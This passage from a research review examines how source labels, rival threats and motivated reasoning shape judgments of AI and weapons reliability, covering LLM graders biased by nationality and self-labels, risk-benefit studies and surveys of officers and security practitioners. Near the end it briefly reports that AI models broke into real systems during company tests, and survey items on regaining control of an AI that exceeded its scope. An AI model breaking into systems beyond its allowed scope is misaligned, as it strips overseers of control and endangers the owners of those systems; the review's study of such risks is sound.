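That belief may well be correct. A system trained on more Chinese text could know more about Chinese tax rules, and expecting this would not be a distortion. The country of origin can also affect where a user's data goes. According to Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chinese policy requires companies to store and process data generated in China within the country. American and Chinese users might therefore reasonably worry about what a company from the other country does with their conversations. Some of the human-like trust items were about honesty and abuse of information, so the lower scores for ZhengheAI may partly reflect such concerns.

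Censorship is another real difference, and it affects the content of answers. Government evaluations of Chinese models have tested for it. A user who expects a system to avoid or slant certain subjects has reason to trust it less on those subjects, but not on unrelated tasks such as long division.

An identical answer is equally accurate whoever produced it, so if a reader can check it, by running the code or adding up the figures, the label should not affect her opinion of it. If she can't check it, the label can be evidence about whether it is true. Suppose she thinks a political claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that an independent system would assert it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Hearing the claim from that system should raise her confidence in it from 50 to 80 percent. If a second system is under pressure to assert the claim, and would do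 so with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false, hearing it from that system should raise her confidence to only about 56 percent.

Different ratings of identical text therefore show a distortion only if readers could verify the text themselves or if the label had no bearing on the subject. Marking down a correct proof because its author is Chinese would be a clear case.

### AI models that judge labelled text

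Companies and researchers increasingly use AI models to grade text, and a label naming the text's source can change those grades too. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, while some attributed the statement to an AI model, to "a person", or to a person from China, France or the United States.

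Average agreement was above 90 percent when the statements were shown without an author. It fell for all four models when the same statements were attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's ratings fell most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3. Mistral's fell by about 4.5, a drop that could have been due to chance.

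DeepSeek is Chinese, so the pattern is the opposite of national loyalty. Its written explanations suggest that it instead marked down statements that did not fit what it associated with the author's country. It rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the ground that the statement departed from Beijing's One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 lowered its rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare from 95 percent to 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", because the statement did not fit the American system.

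Germani and Spitale conclude that the models expect people to share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. If so, the ratings partly reflect how well a statement fits its supposed author rather than whether it is right. The effect also depended on the subject. They found no anti-Chinese bias on environmental topics, and DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to Chinese people.

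### Newer models

The most recent follow-up found much smaller effects, though it used a weaker label. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing quality of four documents out of 10. Only the filename of each document changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked every combination 152 times. On average, "Chen" lowered a document's mark by about 0.05 points with Claude and Gemini and did not lower it with GPT.

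The differences for individual documents were larger than these averages. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points less for a passage from a popular book. With so many repetitions, those differences are unlikely to be noise, but four documents are too few to show what caused them. An auditor who looked only at the average could miss the label's effect on individual documents.

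Popov's result does not show that newer models have lost the bias that Germani and Spitale found. A surname such as Chen does not establish an author's nationality, since many Americans have it. The documents were also about subjects such as chess and economics, on which a Chinese author has no official position to contradict. Repeating the Taiwan test with the 2026 models would be more informative.

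Other labels can still change the scores that fairly recent models give. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen. The models rated sets of story ingredients chosen from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them. Labelling a set as the rating model's "own selection" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had chosen it. All ten models favoured the sets labelled as their own.

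In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) swapped the names on texts by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The "Claude" label tended to raise scores and the "Gemini" label to lower them. All three models come from American companies, so a model's reputation can affect its scores even when nationality is the same.

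### When a model grades a safety test

A safety test can produce thousands of answers, and developers often have another model judge which are harmful. If the grader can see which company or country an answer came from, that label may affect its judgment. Developers may include the label by accident, such as in a filename, or the tested model may state its own name.

A small change in scores can greatly change how many answers fail. Suppose a grader's safety scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point and an average 1 point above the pass mark. About 16 percent of answers fail. If a different label lowers every score by 0.43 points, about 28 percent fail, and the model looks more dangerous although its answers are the same. The effect in safety tests could be much smaller, since Chae and colleagues studied the effect of labels on judgments of taste and did not test questions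 with verifiable answers. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

A second grader is a sensible check for bias in the first. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which tested whether models give socially biased answers, mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the grader, then had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet regrade the answers to all the questions about sex. The scores were similar, even for answers by GPT-5, so there was no sign that GPT-5-mini favoured OpenAI's models. But this kind of comparison can miss a bias that both graders share. All four models in Germani and Spitale's study marked down statements from Chinese authors, so two of them could have agreed closely on the wrong score.

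Reading the grader's explanations may not help either. DeepSeek's explanations cited the author's nationality, but *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that when six models judged creative writing, their explanations never mentioned the author's age, even when it had a large effect on the verdicts.

Removing the labels before grading is safer, because it should stop a grader from reacting to a name or nationality. It won't remove every preference, since a model's style may still identify it. In a second study of 90 AI-written texts, Popov found that GPT and Gemini favoured unlabelled texts from their own model families by about 0.3 and 0.6 points out of 10, respectively. Claude marked its own family's texts down by about 0.3.

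### Origin is not progress

Telling Americans that ZhengheAI is Chinese doesn't tell them whether China is ahead, catching up or falling behind. Liu and colleagues described both chatbots as equally advanced, which is good practice for isolating the effect of origin but gave participants no information about a rival's progress. Each participant also rated only one chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether news of a strong Chinese system would change Americans' trust in their own.

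With a small change, their materials would suit the kind of experiment proposed earlier for drones. All participants would rate DiscoveryAI on the five functionality items, but a randomly chosen half would first read that a Chinese company had just released a better system.

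## Experiments on whether wanting a technology changes how its risks are judged

A competitive threat could distort reliability judgments in two steps. News that a Chinese company had released a better chatbot, for example, might make Americans want their own chatbots to be good, and that desire might then lead them to see less risk in those chatbots. The polls on autonomous weapons support the first step, at least if supporting a weapon's development is a sign of wanting it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested parts of the second step, but mostly in experiments that didn't involve a rival.

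### Benefits and judged risk

People tend to see risk and benefit as opposites. They rate smoking and food additives as risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines and X-rays as beneficial and not very risky. Yet we might expect dangerous technologies to be more useful than average, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) suggests that people derive both ratings from a general good or bad feeling about a technology, which psychologists call "affect".

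In the first of two experiments, 54 students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Half had only about five seconds for each rating, which should have made them rely more on feelings. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. The link between risk and benefit ratings may therefore be fairly weak when people have time to think, as an official reading a test report usually does.

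The second experiment is more relevant here because it gave people new information. At the University of Oregon, 213 students (219 according to the results) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives to American society on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described the benefits as high, the benefits as low, the risks as high or the risks as low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on oil from distant countries, and it did not mention accidents or waste.

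Ratings of risk and benefit generally moved in opposite directions, even though each text covered only one of them. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. But the texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the 657 cases. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved opposite to the prediction in 23 percent.

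Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points. Texts that played down the benefits also lowered it, by 0.14 points, although they were predicted to raise it. The original experiment had also failed to find the predicted increase for two of the three technologies. The result for high benefits did replicate, and it is the relevant one here because a rival makes a technology look more useful. But every group read a text, and people's ratings may drift when they give them twice. The 0.48-point difference between the two benefit texts is therefore probably a better estimate of the effect.

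Even this difference may not be a distortion. The high-benefit text on nuclear power mentioned that it already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could reasonably infer that something so widely used can't be very dangerous. But societies tolerate more danger from useful things, which is a reason to infer the opposite. People may also have understood "risky" to mean "bad on balance". A lower rating would then mean only that the technology now seemed better on balance, and the person might expect just as many accidents as before. Asking people how many accidents they expected would have avoided this ambiguity.

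Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings caused the effect. If feelings did cause it, a threat might not make a technology seem safer, because news of a hostile state's missiles is unpleasant to read, unlike good news about natural gas. Efendic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which photographs of flooded houses made people perceive more risk. A rival's progress could similarly make people uneasy about everything connected with it, including their own side's system, even while making them want that system more.

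### The same table with and without AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), political scientists in Germany, report two preregistered experiments in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They asked people directly which of two systems was more reliable, using questions with a correct answer. The first experiment had 1,692 participants and was about issuing parking permits. The second had 2,464 and was about self-driving cars and about predicting whether prisoners would reoffend after early release.

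Each participant saw a small table of invented test results. In the table about cars, one type of vehicle had completed 223 test drives without a safety-critical incident and 75 with one. The other had completed 107 without an incident and 21 with one. The second type is more reliable, because 16 percent of its drives had an incident, compared with 25 percent for the first. People who look only at the largest number, the first type's 223 incident-free drives, get the answer wrong.

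Hemesath and Tepe randomly labeled the cars either "Automobile A" and "Automobile B" or conventional and self-driving, with the same figures under both sets of labels. They also varied which type had the better figures. Participants chose between two statements about which type was more reliable, and the researchers scored the choice as right or wrong.

Participants had already answered questions about their attitudes to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. Those responses showed whether each person would welcome the correct answer. With neutral labels, attitudes to AI should not affect accuracy. The table below compares the accuracy of people who saw labels mentioning AI with that of people who saw neutral labels.

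| Use of AI | Success rates of the better and worse options | Average share of correct answers | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing parking permits | 83% and 78% of applicants satisfied | 52% | About 20 points more accurate when the answer was very welcome, over 20 points less when very unwelcome | No significant effect |
| Self-driving cars | 84% and 75% of drives without a critical incident | 66% | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
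| Predicting reoffending | 83% and 78% of favourable forecasts correct | 61% | Less accurate when unwelcome, no significant change when welcome | Up to 15 points less accurate when unwelcome |

These effects are large, but the 52 percent for parking permits is barely above chance. Many participants in that experiment probably didn't work out the percentages and may have just picked the option they expected to be better. Their attitudes may therefore have replaced the evidence rather than changed how they read it. People did better with the table about cars, where attitudes mattered about as much, so guessing is probably not the whole explanation.

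Attitudes to AI mattered in all three cases, but views on regulation clearly mattered only for prisoners. Hemesath and Tepe suggest that attitudes to AI are more emotional, while political parties have argued too little about AI regulation for people to be attached to a side. Predicting reoffending, however, involves crime and justice, and many people already have strong political views about those. Wanting regulation may also be a poor guide to what someone hopes the table will show. A person may want strict rules for AI because she thinks it works very well. The correlation between wanting stricter regulation and having negative attitudes to AI was only 0.31.

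Poor measurement may also explain the difference. The researchers had planned to combine several questions about regulation, but the answers were so weakly related that they used only one. The effects were stronger when they used another question, about whether individuals should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves.

In the German experiments, general attitudes influenced how people read evidence more than policy preferences did. If that difference is real, the effect of a threat would depend on which of the two it changes. The polls on autonomous weapons show that mentioning a rival changes what people want their government to do, which is a policy preference, like a view on regulation. A voter who reluctantly supports a weapon because a rival has one may therefore read its test results much as she did before, though her reading may change if she comes to feel proud or fond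 of the weapon.

### Wishful thinking under threat

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that, unlike Hemesath and Tepe's, frightened participants to test whether people misjudge evidence that something bad is about to happen.

In the first experiment, researchers connected 60 people in Amsterdam to a device that gave mild electric shocks. A striped pattern tilted left or right appeared on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and participants said which way it tilted. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock in the next few seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers didn't affect whether a shock came, and correct answers could earn money, so participants had good reason to report what they saw.

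Participants identified the tilt correctly 72 percent of the time when the pattern was harmless and 69 percent when it could bring a shock. The gap was about 2 percentage points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and found gaps of 17, 4 and 8 points. Across all participants in the four experiments, accuracy averaged 78 percent for harmless patterns and 70 percent for threatening ones.

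Larger bonuses for accuracy mostly didn't reduce wishful thinking. The researchers raised the bonus from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, and by a factor of up to 200 in the later ones. In the first three experiments, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated more, but they were no more accurate and their wishful thinking did not decrease.

Participants in the fourth experiment had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the 100 dots on a screen were red or blue, so they could improve their answers by counting. A higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among the 38 percent who said they sometimes counted, but not among the 53 percent who never did. People who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed little wishful thinking at either bonus level. Participants chose whether to count, so other differences between these groups may have contributed to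 the results.

If the same is true of officials, rewarding them for accurate judgments will help only if they can also get better evidence, for instance by ordering more trials. In a race, an official may not have time for more trials and may have to rely on an ambiguous test report, and wishful thinking was strongest when the evidence was ambiguous.

The size of the threat made little difference. People who could lose £5 reported more anxiety than people who could lose 10 pence, but their wishful thinking was only 2.7 points greater, which could be due to chance. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same possible earnings either as money that participants might lose or as money they might gain. Participants showed about 14 points of wishful thinking when the researchers described losses, but were slightly pessimistic, by about 5 points, when they described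 gains. Wanting something good may therefore affect judgment differently from fearing something bad, such as a rival's progress.

But it isn't obvious what a frightened official would deceive herself about. In these experiments, participants misjudged evidence about whether the bad outcome was coming. The closest equivalent is an official who reads ambiguous intelligence about a rival's missiles and underestimates their number, which would make her own side's missile defence seem less necessary. Wishful thinking would make the defence seem more reliable only if she saw it as her protection, so that a failed trial would itself frighten her. This is plausible, but Engelmann and colleagues gave participants no protection whose quality they could misjudge.

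Researchers could test the effect of a threat by telling participants that a coin toss will decide whether they face a loss of £5, which an imaginary detection system would prevent if it worked. All participants would read the same test results and earn a bonus for estimating the system's failure rate correctly. The coin toss carries no information about the system, so if the people facing the loss gave lower estimates than the others, the threat would have distorted their judgment.

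### How honest readers can discount the same report

Random assignment of the threat matters because people who dislike a conclusion often also have honest reasons to distrust evidence for it. Tappin and colleagues object to many studies of motivated reasoning on these grounds.

Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a missile defence system works, while Ben thinks the chance is 20 percent. Neither cares which of them is right. Both read a report from testers that the system works. They agree that the testers are equally likely to be careful or careless, and that reports are right 90 percent of the time if the testers are careful and 50 percent of the time if they are careless.

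In Anna's view, careful testers would have reported that the system works with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Careless testers would have done so with probability 0.5. After reading the report, she should therefore put the chance that the testers are careful at 0.74/(0.74 + 0.5), or about 60 percent. For Ben, the probability that careful testers would write this report is only

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

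so he should put the chance that they are careful at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent. If the report had said that the system fails, Ben would have thought better of the testers and Anna worse. Each would seem to favour congenial research, although both followed Bayes' rule exactly and neither wanted a particular answer.

The report should still raise Anna's estimate that the system works from 80 to about 90 percent, and Ben's from 20 to about 37 percent, even though Ben now thinks less of the testers.

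In the German experiments, this applies more to the statement about self-driving cars than to the statements about parking permits. The statement that self-driving cars "are more reliable than conventional automobiles" is a general claim, but the table supporting it covered only 426 drives. If the two types were equally reliable, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Someone who had read a lot about crashes of self-driving cars could honestly reject the claim. The statements about parking permits said only that applicants rated one way of processing applications better than the other. Beliefs about AI in general shouldn't affect how someone reads a table of those ratings. Yet attitudes mattered about as much for parking permits as for cars, which is hard to explain without some bias, though many of the participants who judged the permit statements may have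 been guessing.

Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge the problem and suggest varying the stated source of the data, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats the role of prior beliefs as an open question, along with whether motivated reasoning is irrational.

The objection does not apply to the shock experiments because the researchers switched which tilt was dangerous, so participants had no reason to expect more harmless patterns than dangerous ones. Switching the tilt also manipulated the motive, as Merola recommends.

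Randomly assigning news about a rival would make people like Anna and Ben equally common in both groups, but the news could still justify a higher estimate, as when learning of the careful rival raised the estimate from 60 to 69 percent. With the same testers as before, an honest reader of a favourable report would then put the chance that they are careful at 57 percent, compared with 54 percent without the news. Honest updating would therefore be too small to explain a change of 10 or 15 points in people's opinion of the testers.

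The design of *The Fake News Effect* could remove even this small complication. Participants first give an estimate that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then see a message saying that the truth is higher, or lower, and judge whether the source is telling the truth or lying. Since they consider both directions equally likely, they should think a truthful source and a lying one are equally likely to send either message, so the message should not change their opinion of the source. But people tended to trust messages that suited their politics on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change.

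Researchers could apply this method to a rival by telling a random half of participants about the rival's progress before asking everyone to estimate the system's failure rate. The estimates would then already include any honest change of mind caused by the news. Each participant would next see a message saying that the true rate is higher or lower than their estimate. If participants who had heard about the rival were more inclined than the others to believe that the true rate is lower, the most likely explanation would be that they wanted it to be lower.

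### Reluctant acceptance of nuclear power

A threat can also make people accept a technology without making them like it. In the 2000s, British politicians increasingly presented nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Bickerstaff, Lorenzoni and colleagues studied the public's response with discussion groups and a national survey in *Reframing nuclear power in the UK energy debate* (2008). When the groups discussed nuclear power alongside climate change, many participants reconsidered their position and came to what the researchers call "reluctant acceptance". They weighed one risk against the other and still had misgivings about nuclear power.

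Corner, Venables and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,822 people in Britain for *Nuclear power, climate change and energy security*. Only a minority accepted nuclear power unconditionally. People who worried more about climate change and energy security were generally less favourable to it. But when a question let people express both dislike of nuclear power and conditional support for it, those who worried more were more supportive.

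The people most worried about climate change were not among the warmest towards nuclear power, as they should have been if needing a technology made people feel good about it. Going without nuclear power seemed worse to them, but they still objected to it, which fits the acceptance threshold better. The people who saw AI as risky and were slightly more supportive of its military uses may have reasoned in a similar way. However, a correlation can't establish this, and environmentalists had opposed nuclear power long before most people worried about the climate. People also find it easier to agree with a statement that includes their own objection. And a person who accepts nuclear power reluctantly may still have come to think it slightly safer, as many of the Oregon students did.

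Corner and colleagues conclude that worry about climate change and energy security will increase acceptance of nuclear power only in limited circumstances, once people think their preferred options have run out. Reluctant supporters might therefore withdraw their support if wind power became cheap enough, even if they learned nothing new about reactors. Someone who had become convinced that reactors were safe would have less reason to withdraw support.

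## Military officers and security practitioners judging AI

Most participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, not the officers and security officials who approve weapons and think about adversaries as part of their job. Such professionals may be harder to mislead, because they know more about weapons and how militaries test them. But they also have more to lose if a rival's system is ready first, which gives them a stronger motive to believe that their own is ready.

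### Officers at the war colleges

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include many future generals and admirals. A conjoint experiment gives each person several descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature changes people's answers.

Nearly 100 officers took part in October 2023, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary of the study. Each read nine scenarios, all set in a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a "peer adversary". The scenarios varied in what the technology did, how well it performed, how many people it killed or saved, who regulated it and which other countries had adopted it. For each scenario, officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale,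 which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
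| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other adopters | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one believes it will reliably perform as expected. This definition combines support for using the technology with a judgment of its reliability, so the largest effect may have little to do with reliability. An officer who reads that a weapon killed over a thousand civilians may say she distrusts it because she finds those deaths unacceptable, even if the weapon hit exactly what its operators aimed at.

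The last row of the table is the most relevant to competitive threat framing. Lushenko had predicted that officers would trust AI more when adversaries also used it, but average trust was about 0.65 whichever country had adopted it. In written comments, some officers said they felt less confident if an adversary had the technology. One pointed out that China might also have developed ways to counter it, which is a sensible inference. The missile official reasoned in the opposite direction, taking a rival's system as a sign that the technology works.

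Judging by the intervals Lushenko gives for other features, the null result has a margin of error of about 0.06 in either direction for the difference between any two countries. A rival's adoption therefore probably didn't affect trust as much as maximum precision did, but it could have affected trust as much as a high contribution to the mission.

Every scenario also named another country as an adopter, so the experiment can show whether officers react differently to adoption by China and by France, but not whether they trust a system more when any other country has it. In the surveys on autonomous weapons, news about allies and news about rivals both raised public support, and this experiment would miss such a shared effect. If officers consider allies and rivals equally good judges of technology, the lack of a difference suggests that the threat itself added little to their trust.

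The scenarios also did not vary the prospect of defeat. All the officers read about a war with a peer adversary, and none read that the United States was losing. The closest feature was the technology's contribution to the mission, but that partly reflects how well the technology performs, so an officer who trusts a more effective system more may not be responding to fear of losing.

According to Lushenko's earlier summary, a lack of oversight reduced officers' trust even in scenarios where China or Russia was adopting the technology. So officers did not treat a rival's adoption as an excuse for skipping regulation, though the sample was so small that the experiment could have missed a modest change.

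Lushenko then gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. This looks like a lower acceptance threshold, because the cadets knew how imprecise a system was and tolerated the imprecision when the system was useful enough.

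### Friendly or enemy aircraft

A questionnaire can't show whether officers rely on AI too much when they use it. Horowitz, who ran some of the surveys on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn studied overreliance on AI with a task that has right and wrong answers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could tell from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures, with some features partly or completely hidden.

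In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

With other characteristics held constant, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with a little more, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it and grow more discerning once they know a lot.

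However, a switch is a mistake only if the first answer was right, so another of their results is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI knowledge increased.

People's general attitudes to AI also affected how they used information about testing. Those with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to follow an algorithm that had finished its testing than one that hadn't. For those with less trust, the testing made little difference. This resembles the German experiments, in which attitudes to AI affected how people read a table of test results. But someone who distrusts AI may have honest doubts about the people who test it, as Ben did about the testers of the missile defence system.

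### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or younger.

The researchers define "automation bias" as following wrong advice from the AI and "algorithm aversion" as rejecting correct advice. They measured both in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The published headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

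Cadets seemed no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to follow good advice.

That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although the researchers describe selecting rounds in which it disagreed. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so they should have received it in about 524 rounds. Randomly chosen advice on a question with two possible answers should contradict the first answer about half the time, or in about 262 of those rounds, yet the analysis covers 516. The researchers count advice as followed only when a participant switched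 to it, so a cadet who kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it would have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If such rounds were included, the 44 and 45 percent figures are weak evidence about algorithm aversion in either group.

The finding that cadets followed less wrong advice than the public is more solid, but its cause is unclear. Cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. When two sources disagree on a question with two equally likely answers, it makes sense to follow the one that is right more often. Someone who is right 52 percent of the time should therefore defer to almost any competent adviser, but someone who is right 77 percent of the time should defer only to a very good one. Cadets would follow less bad advice even if both groups applied this rule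 equally well.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five pictures measure a person's skill only roughly, so differences in skill may still explain part of the gap. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys, and the public sample covered nine countries, not just the United States. West Point's AI training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that. Once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, though their model would have missed a pattern in which following wrong advice first rises with knowledge and then falls.

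Cadets also responded more sensibly to information about testing. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the comparable public sample. Advisers described as tested were right no more often than untested ones, but participants had no way of knowing that, so it was rational to give their advice more weight. Cadets may therefore be better at using evidence about reliability, as well as less inclined to follow a machine.

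The questionnaire at the end of the experiment came even closer to a reliability judgment, with an item on whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, slightly more disagreed than agreed. Cadets were more likely than the public both to call AI dangerous and to agree that it has many beneficial applications. This group-level pattern is not what we would expect if liking a technology made it seem safer.

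The aircraft task includes an enemy and a few seconds of time pressure, but no rival with its own AI, no deadline for getting a system into service, and no reason to want the algorithm to be good. It therefore tests how well cadets judge an algorithm when they lose nothing by rejecting its advice. An officer who has spent three years on a programme might lose a great deal by admitting that its product fails, particularly if a rival's system is about to enter service.

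### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with much longer careers. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, received 111 responses to 350 invitations between April and July 2026. Eighty-seven percent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

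The institute recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so people already interested in AI risk were probably more likely to take part. It developed the survey with input from the Forecasting Research Institute and support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The recruitment method and the funder's views are both reasons not to treat the percentages as the opinion of the whole profession, though the funder's views don't make the answers wrong.

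Respondents worried about adversaries and about AI itself. When asked to name the top three threats AI posed to national security, 72 percent included its misuse by adversaries, and 39 percent included humans gradually giving up control to AI. Their greatest concern about military use was that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders could control, and their third greatest was that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority.

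On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent of the practitioners favoured a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. In the Fox News poll of voters, eight in ten chose careful development, but that question offered no middle option. Only 2 percent of the practitioners thought AI offered the military no significant opportunities. These answers concern the value of AI and the pace of its development, not whether any particular system was ready.

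Unlike almost every other study, the survey measured both how likely respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe was and how much risk they thought society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10 million people before 2050. Respondents chose from ranges of probability, and 26 percent put the risk at 10 percent or higher. On acceptable risk, 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to set one.

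The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above their tolerance. That majority is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could have been slightly above or below their limits. About 25 people clearly thought the risk exceeded what society should accept, and 22 clearly thought it did not.

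Those 25 had evidently not persuaded themselves that AI was safe enough to justify the race. The 22 may not have done so either, since some may have had good reasons for a low estimate or a high limit. The institute has invited other researchers to analyse the data, so someone could compare the individual answers, though this would show only a correlation. If people who feared a loss of American superiority estimated a lower risk of catastrophe than their colleagues did, wishful thinking would be one possible explanation. If they gave similar estimates but set higher limits, competition would seem to affect mainly how much risk they accept.

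Respondents had more confidence in safeguards in principle than in the institutions that would have to apply them. Roughly three quarters rated the effectiveness of testing and evaluation against catastrophic risks at 4 or 5 out of 5. In written answers, however, many said that the government lacked the expertise to test AI systems independently and relied too much on what companies told it. Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, also rated their confidence that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, about a quarter were somewhat confident, and nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

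The survey closed before several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Tkeshelashvili says in the institute's press release that those incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### What expertise could protect against

Training probably helps people avoid following a machine's bad advice when they can check the answer themselves, as a cadet can by looking at the shape of a wing. This protection is useful but narrow. Practitioners who can't test a system independently may know a great deal about China's navy and still have to rely on a company's description of how often its software fails.

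Experts are even more likely than the public to have already heard about a rival's progress. If thinking about China has distorted an experienced officer's judgment, it may have done so gradually over her career. A randomised experiment would not detect that distortion, because officers assigned to read about China and those assigned to read about France would both already have it.

Expertise doesn't remove a motive to favor one's own side. An officer who understands testing can spot a weak trial more easily than a civilian can, but she can also think of more reasons to dismiss a failed trial of her own side's system. Research on forensic experts hired by one side suggests that loyalty can affect experts' findings, but none of the studies of officers and practitioners gave participants a reason to want a good result and then measured how they read the evidence.

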